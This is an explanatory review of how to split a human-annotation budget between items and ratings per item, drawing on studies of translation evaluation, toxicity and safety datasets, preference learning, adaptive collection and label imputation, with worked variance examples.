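*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) studied how to rank machine translation systems. Professional translators marked errors in translations of 181 documents, made by 15 systems into German and 13 into Chinese. Three translators rated every translation, giving nearly 140,000 ratings of short passages. Riley and colleagues simulated many smaller studies by sampling from these ratings, and measured how often a second study would confirm every significant difference found in the first.

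For the same number of ratings, studies with one rating per document were consistently more stable than studies with two ratings on half as many documents. The translators' rankings of the systems suggest that this is because much of their disagreement about single documents averages out over many. On a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation, two translators' rankings on a single document agreed at only 0.40 for German and 0.29 for Chinese. Over all the documents they shared, agreement rose to 0.69 for German and 0.85 for Chinese.

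Stability also depended on which translator rated which translations. For German, it roughly doubled when the same translator rated every system's version of a document, because a strict translator then lowers every system's score. Riley and colleagues caution that a different number of ratings may work better for other tasks and less expert annotators.

### The variance of an overall mean

A short derivation shows why one rating per item works well here. Suppose a developer wants to estimate a new model's win rate, the chance that a random person prefers its response to the old model's on a random prompt. The share of people who prefer the new response varies between comparisons with variance $V_b$. Within a comparison, individual votes vary around that share with average variance $V_w$.

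If K people judge a comparison, their observed share varies around the overall win rate with variance $V_b + V_w/K$. Averaging over N randomly chosen comparisons, with new people for each one, divides this by N:

$$\text{variance of the mean} = \frac{V_b}{N} + \frac{V_w}{N \times K}.$$

The budget fixes N × K, so the second term is the same for every design. The first term shrinks as N grows, so the best design has the largest possible N, which means K = 1.

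Suppose the win rate is 60% and the shares vary between comparisons with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Then $V_b$ is 0.04 and $V_w$ is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.04, or 0.20. With 10,000 judgments, the standard error of the win rate is 0.49 percentage points if K is 1, 0.53 if K is 2, 0.77 if K is 10 and 2.05 if K is 100. Collecting two labels per comparison instead of one therefore raises the error by only 8%, and it lets researchers measure how often people disagree.

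The result assumes that a new comparison costs nothing beyond the judgment itself. If preparing one costs as much as c judgments, the variance is lowest when

$$K = \sqrt{c \times V_w / V_b}.$$

In the example, if preparing a comparison costs as much as five judgments, five people should judge it. The argument also fails if the developer only cares about a fixed set of prompts. Once every prompt has a judgment, the rest of the budget can only go to more people per prompt.

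### Up to 100 ratings per item

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They simulated ratings resembling those in real datasets, including one of toxic comments and one of offensive tweets. Model A's answers followed the same distribution as people's, while model B's differed slightly. They then asked how many items and ratings a test would need to detect that A was better.

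With a fixed budget of 2,500 ratings, concentrating them on fewer items made the difference easier to detect, and the researchers suggest that as many as 100 ratings per item can be worthwhile. Even with 1,000 items, a significant result required at least 25 ratings per item. These figures are for the mean absolute error, the average distance between a model's answer and people's average answer to the same item. When the researchers instead counted the items on which model A came closer to people's average answer, using more items with fewer ratings each worked better.

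The mean absolute error needs many ratings per item because it depends on an accurate average for each item. Suppose single answers vary around an item's average with a standard deviation of one point, and model A is exactly right on average while model B is 0.3 points too high. With one human answer and one answer from each model per item, A appears to be off by 1.13 points and B by 1.15. Noise hides almost the whole difference, and adding items would only measure the small remaining gap more precisely. With 100 human answers and 100 from each model per item, A appears to be off by 0.11 points and B by 0.30. At a budget of 2,500 human ratings, the gap is about 1.2 times its standard error with one human answer per item and 5.8 times with 100.

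Part of this gain doesn't require more people, because K in the simulation is also the number of answers each model gives, and model answers are usually much cheaper than human ratings. If the analyst already knew both models' average answers exactly, the gap in the example would be 6.2 standard errors with one human rating per item and 9.4 with 100. Extra human ratings would still help, but much less.

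Pandita and colleagues report that more ratings per item also worked better in their earlier study, *Forest vs Tree*, this time with categorical answers. Across five datasets, 1,000 or fewer ratings in total were often enough if each item had more than ten.

### When the same people rate many items

Both of those studies treated the ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one. In May 2026, Pandita and colleagues dropped this assumption. They repeatedly resampled real ratings from DICES-350, either drawing new raters for each conversation or drawing one group of people and using their ratings of every selected conversation. As in the earlier simulations, they tested whether an analyst could tell a model that matched people's answers from one with some answers replaced at random.

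With 30% of the answers replaced, the best K for the mean absolute error was 40 when each conversation had new raters and 100 when the same people rated everything. A budget of 1,000 ratings was enough either way. With 20% replaced, the models were harder to tell apart, and following the same people across conversations also raised the budget:

| Measure on DICES-350 | Ratings needed, new people each time | Ratings needed, same people throughout |
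|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error in label shares | 1,000 | 2,500 |
| Conversations on which each model is closer | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Accuracy at predicting the majority label | 25,000 | Not enough at 50,000 |

The budget rises because a strict person is strict in every conversation, so their strictness doesn't average out across conversations. When the same people rate everything, K is also the total number of people in the study, however many conversations they rate. The rise in K from 40 to 100 may therefore reflect a need for more people in total as well as more people per conversation.

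The exact optimum is uncertain because 100 was the largest K tested, and it also depends on the dataset. For the toxic comments dataset, groups of people rated comments in batches of 20. Keeping those batches together during resampling raised the best K for the mean absolute error only from 9 to 20, although some measures needed five times as many ratings. The dataset has only about five ratings per comment, so larger values of K reuse the same ratings and can't show what additional people would have said.

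### Spreading labels in emotion data

A study from October 2026 again favors spreading the budget. In *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting*, Wen, Zhang and Tan (2026) used three collections of conversations in which three annotators had labeled the emotion in each turn. They hid some of the labels and predicted how all three annotators would label the next turn. They compared spreading the visible labels evenly over the turns with showing all three labels on some turns and none on the rest.

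The even plan gave better predictions in all 15 tests, and the difference was significant in 14. The tests covered five budgets for each collection, from 0.5 to 2.5 labels per turn. Every turn counted toward the score, so leaving a turn without labels made the score worse.

In a separate test, Wen and colleagues predicted one annotator's label from other annotators' labels on the same turn, and found that the value of extra labels fell quickly. In one collection, the first extra label raised the probability given to the correct answer by about 79% on a geometric average, and the second raised it by another 25%. In the collection with the smallest gains, the increases were 20% and 7%. Spreading labels evenly across items makes sense when returns fall like this and the goal is to predict something about every item. But two or three labels may still be too few to measure how divided people are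 on a particular item.

### Three uses of 10,000 judgments

The same budget can serve three aims: to estimate an overall win rate, the vote share on one comparison, or a subgroup's average. Suppose the budget is 10,000 judgments and the comparisons vary as in the win-rate example. People also differ in how often they favor the new model, with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, and 10% of them belong to the subgroup. If J people share the work evenly, the variance of the overall mean is

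$$\frac{V_b}{N} + \frac{V_p}{J} + \frac{V_r}{N \times K},$$

where $V_p$ is the variance between people, 0.0225, and $V_r$ is the remaining variance of a single vote, 0.1775. The subgroup's average has the same three terms, with its own numbers of comparisons, people and judgments. The table gives standard errors in percentage points, assuming that the collector spreads the subgroup's members evenly over the comparisons and that the single comparison divides people equally.

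| Comparisons | Judgments on each | People | Overall win rate | One comparison's vote share | Subgroup's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 100 | 1.6 | 50 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 50 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 100 | 1.7 | 16 | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.8 | 16 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.5 | 5 | 5.3 |
| 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 2.1 | 5 | 2.6 |

One judgment on each of 10,000 comparisons gives the best estimate of the overall win rate, but only if the judgments come from many people. With 100 people, the differences between them account for most of the error, so adding comparisons barely helps.

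The precision of a comparison's estimated vote share depends on how many people judge it. About 100 people are usually enough to come within ten percentage points of the true share, but coming within five points takes about 384. A collector with 10,000 judgments can estimate the share to within ten points on about 100 comparisons, or to within five points on 26.

The precision of the subgroup's average depends mostly on how many of its members take part, as in DICES-350. Here, hiring 2,000 people instead of 100 raises that number from 10 to 200, but each person then makes only five judgments. Recruiting and training 2,000 people also costs more, and this budget doesn't include that expense.

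None of these designs gives a precise estimate of what the subgroup thinks of a particular comparison. Even with 100 judgments per comparison, only about ten come from members. A standard error of five percentage points requires judgments from 100 members. If members make up a tenth of a random panel, each comparison needs 1,000 judgments, and the budget covers only ten comparisons. A collector who recruited only members could cover 100 comparisons with the same budget.

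### Dense against sparse labels at equal size

These calculations concern estimates, but a developer may care more about the trained model. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (Lin and Brown, 2026) compared training on dense and sparse labels in six simulated control tasks, such as moving a ball to a target without touching hazards. Each task had two or four simulated annotators, each of which was a formula for scoring behavior. Annotators in the same task had different goals, such as different targets or speeds, but all heavily penalized breaking the same safety rule. The aim was to learn this shared rule from their comparisons and apply it to new goals.

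In the dense version, all annotators in a task judged the same batches of 16 comparisons. In the sparse version, each annotator judged separate batches, so no two shared a comparison, but the total number of judgments was the same. Lin and Brown trained agents with two methods, one that learns a reward model first and one that learns behavior directly from the comparisons. Safety cost is scaled so that an agent trained without regard to safety scores 1.

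| Training method | Task score, dense | Task score, sparse | Safety cost, dense | Safety cost, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a reward model | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| Directly from comparisons | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.02 | 0.10 |

Lin and Brown describe the direct method's loss of safety as slight. The loss is small compared with ignoring safety altogether, but the cost is still about five times that with dense labels. In the task with hazards, the cost rose from 0.06 to 0.25. Each result comes from only three training runs, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

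The sparse version had no overlap, but it still linked all 16 comparisons in a batch to the same annotator. When Lin and Brown used smaller batches and kept the total number of comparisons fixed, safety became significantly worse. The experiment suggests that a method can often do without overlap if it has enough linked judgments from each annotator.

The simulated annotators are much easier to learn from than real people. Each supplied about 80,000 comparisons and applied the safety rule consistently. They also agreed about the one thing the method was meant to learn. The experiment shows that sparse labels can preserve a consensus among a few types of annotators, but it doesn't test whether such labels preserve a preference that only a few people hold.

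### Choosing the next judgment

A collector doesn't have to fix the whole design in advance. In adaptive collection, the answers so far determine who judges what next. One approach is to choose the judgment with the highest value of information, the amount by which the answer is expected to improve a decision. Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Marformer*, give the standard formula, which in simpler notation is

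$$\text{value} = \sum_y P(y)\,\big[L(a \mid y) - L(a_y \mid y)\big].$$

Here y is a possible answer, a is the decision the developer would make now, and $a_y$ is the best decision after hearing y. L is the expected loss from a decision given y.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that most members of a subgroup find a response offensive. Keeping the response causes a loss of 10 units if they do and none if they don't, while dropping it causes a loss of 4 either way. The expected loss from keeping it is 3, so the developer would keep it. The developer could first ask one member, who has an 80% chance of calling it offensive if most members do and a 20% chance if most don't.

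There is a 38% chance that this person will call the response offensive. If they do, the probability that most members agree rises to 63% and the expected cost of keeping the response rises to 6.3 units, so the developer would drop it and save 2.3 units. If they don't, the decision stays the same. Asking this person is worth 0.38 × 2.3, or about 0.9 units, so the developer should ask if asking costs less than that. Asking someone whose opinion is unrelated to the subgroup's would be worth nothing.

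The result depends on the loss the developer chooses. If the only goal is to get the majority's choice right, another judgment has no value once the majority is clear, even if it would show who dissents and why. A collector who wants to find minority judgments has to include them in the goal.

van der Meer, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested rules that choose annotators for their differences. They simulated collection with existing labels, adding one person's label at a time to each selected text. One rule picked the available person who had most often given the rarest label so far. Another picked the person whose past texts and labels were least like those of the other people available. The table shows results for DICES-990, which has about 73 labels per conversation. Divergence measures how far the trained model's predictions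 are from people's labels, so lower is better.

| Labels used for training | Labels saved | Divergence from all annotators' combined labels | Divergence from the worst-predicted tenth of annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| All labels | 0% | 0.105 | 0.479 |
| One random person at a time | 37% | 0.100 | 0.453 |
| Person most inclined to the rarest label | 33% | 0.101 | 0.450 |
| Person least like the others | 30% | 0.142 | 0.370 |

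The best rule saved 38% of the labels, but choosing people at random saved almost as many. Most of the saving therefore came from stopping early rather than from choosing particular people. Picking the person least like the others improved predictions for the annotators whom the model predicted worst, but worsened the fit to the group as a whole.

That rule also overstated disagreement. By the end of the simulation, only 17% of the conversations had about the same level of disagreement as in the full data, compared with 64% under random selection. For example, if 10% of people prefer response B, and a collector chooses half of the annotators from this group and half at random, B will get 55% of the votes. The collector can correct this share by weighting each judgment according to how likely the rule was to select that person, but only if they recorded those probabilities.

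Choosing annotators made little difference on the Measuring Hate Speech corpus and a collection of tweets about moral values, which have only three or four labels per text. The simulation was limited to people who had already labeled a text, so there were few to choose from, whereas someone collecting new labels could ask other people.

Adaptive rules can also do worse than spreading labels evenly. Wen and colleagues trained a model to predict which turns of a conversation would benefit most from more labels. Allocating labels by its predictions beat an even spread at every budget in two of their collections but did worse in the third, where the available features barely predicted which turns needed labels. They recommend testing such a rule on a small calibration sample before relying on it.

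### Predicting a judgment instead of collecting it

A cheaper option is to predict the empty cells of the annotation table. Marformer is a neural network that does this for any table with missing values. During training, some filled cells are hidden and the network learns to predict them from the others. It then gives a probability for each possible answer in every empty cell. On three kinds of artificial data, including simulated annotations, it matched or beat older statistical methods, some of which were given the correct form of the model. On a real annotation dataset, it beat the comparison methods when it had the largest training set.

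The probabilities show how uncertain each prediction is, and replacing them with the most likely answer would remove minority judgments. If the network correctly gives each of ten people a 70% chance of choosing A, about three of them would choose B. Filling all ten cells with A erases their judgments. Keeping the probabilities preserves the expected share but doesn't show which people would choose B.

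The predictions also depend on why cells are empty. Marformer's training assumes that values are missing completely at random, meaning that whether a cell is filled is unrelated to any of the answers. Singh and colleagues say they haven't verified this for the real dataset. The assumption would probably fail in PRISM, where participants chose their own topics, since people's interests are related to their views. Adaptive collection also violates the assumption, because earlier answers determine which cells get filled. Singh and colleagues leave a training method for that case to a later paper.

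Filling empty cells also can't reveal a preference that appears in none of the responses, and it adds no information about people who didn't take part.

Collectors can use a sample of real judgments to correct predictions. Prediction-powered inference takes the average prediction over all items and corrects it by the average error on a random sample that people have labeled. *Paying for Too Many Tokens?* (2026) tested how large this sample has to be, using a language model's labels for 1,000 videos. With 80 human labels, estimates of one effect of negative sentiment were too high by 0.95 on average, with a standard deviation of 3.73 across samples. With 200 labels, the average error fell to 0.16 and the standard deviation to 0.41.

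A correction that works for the population can still fail a minority. Suppose the predictions are right on average for 90% of people, but 20 percentage points too low for a subgroup that makes up the other 10%. The average error in a random sample is then about two points. Adding two points to every prediction corrects the overall average but leaves the subgroup's predictions 18 points too low. To correct those, the collector needs a sample of the subgroup's judgments, and 200 random labels would include only about 20 from the subgroup. If the people in a minority share an unpopular view but no recorded trait, the collector must first collect enough linked judgments to find them before drawing such a sample.
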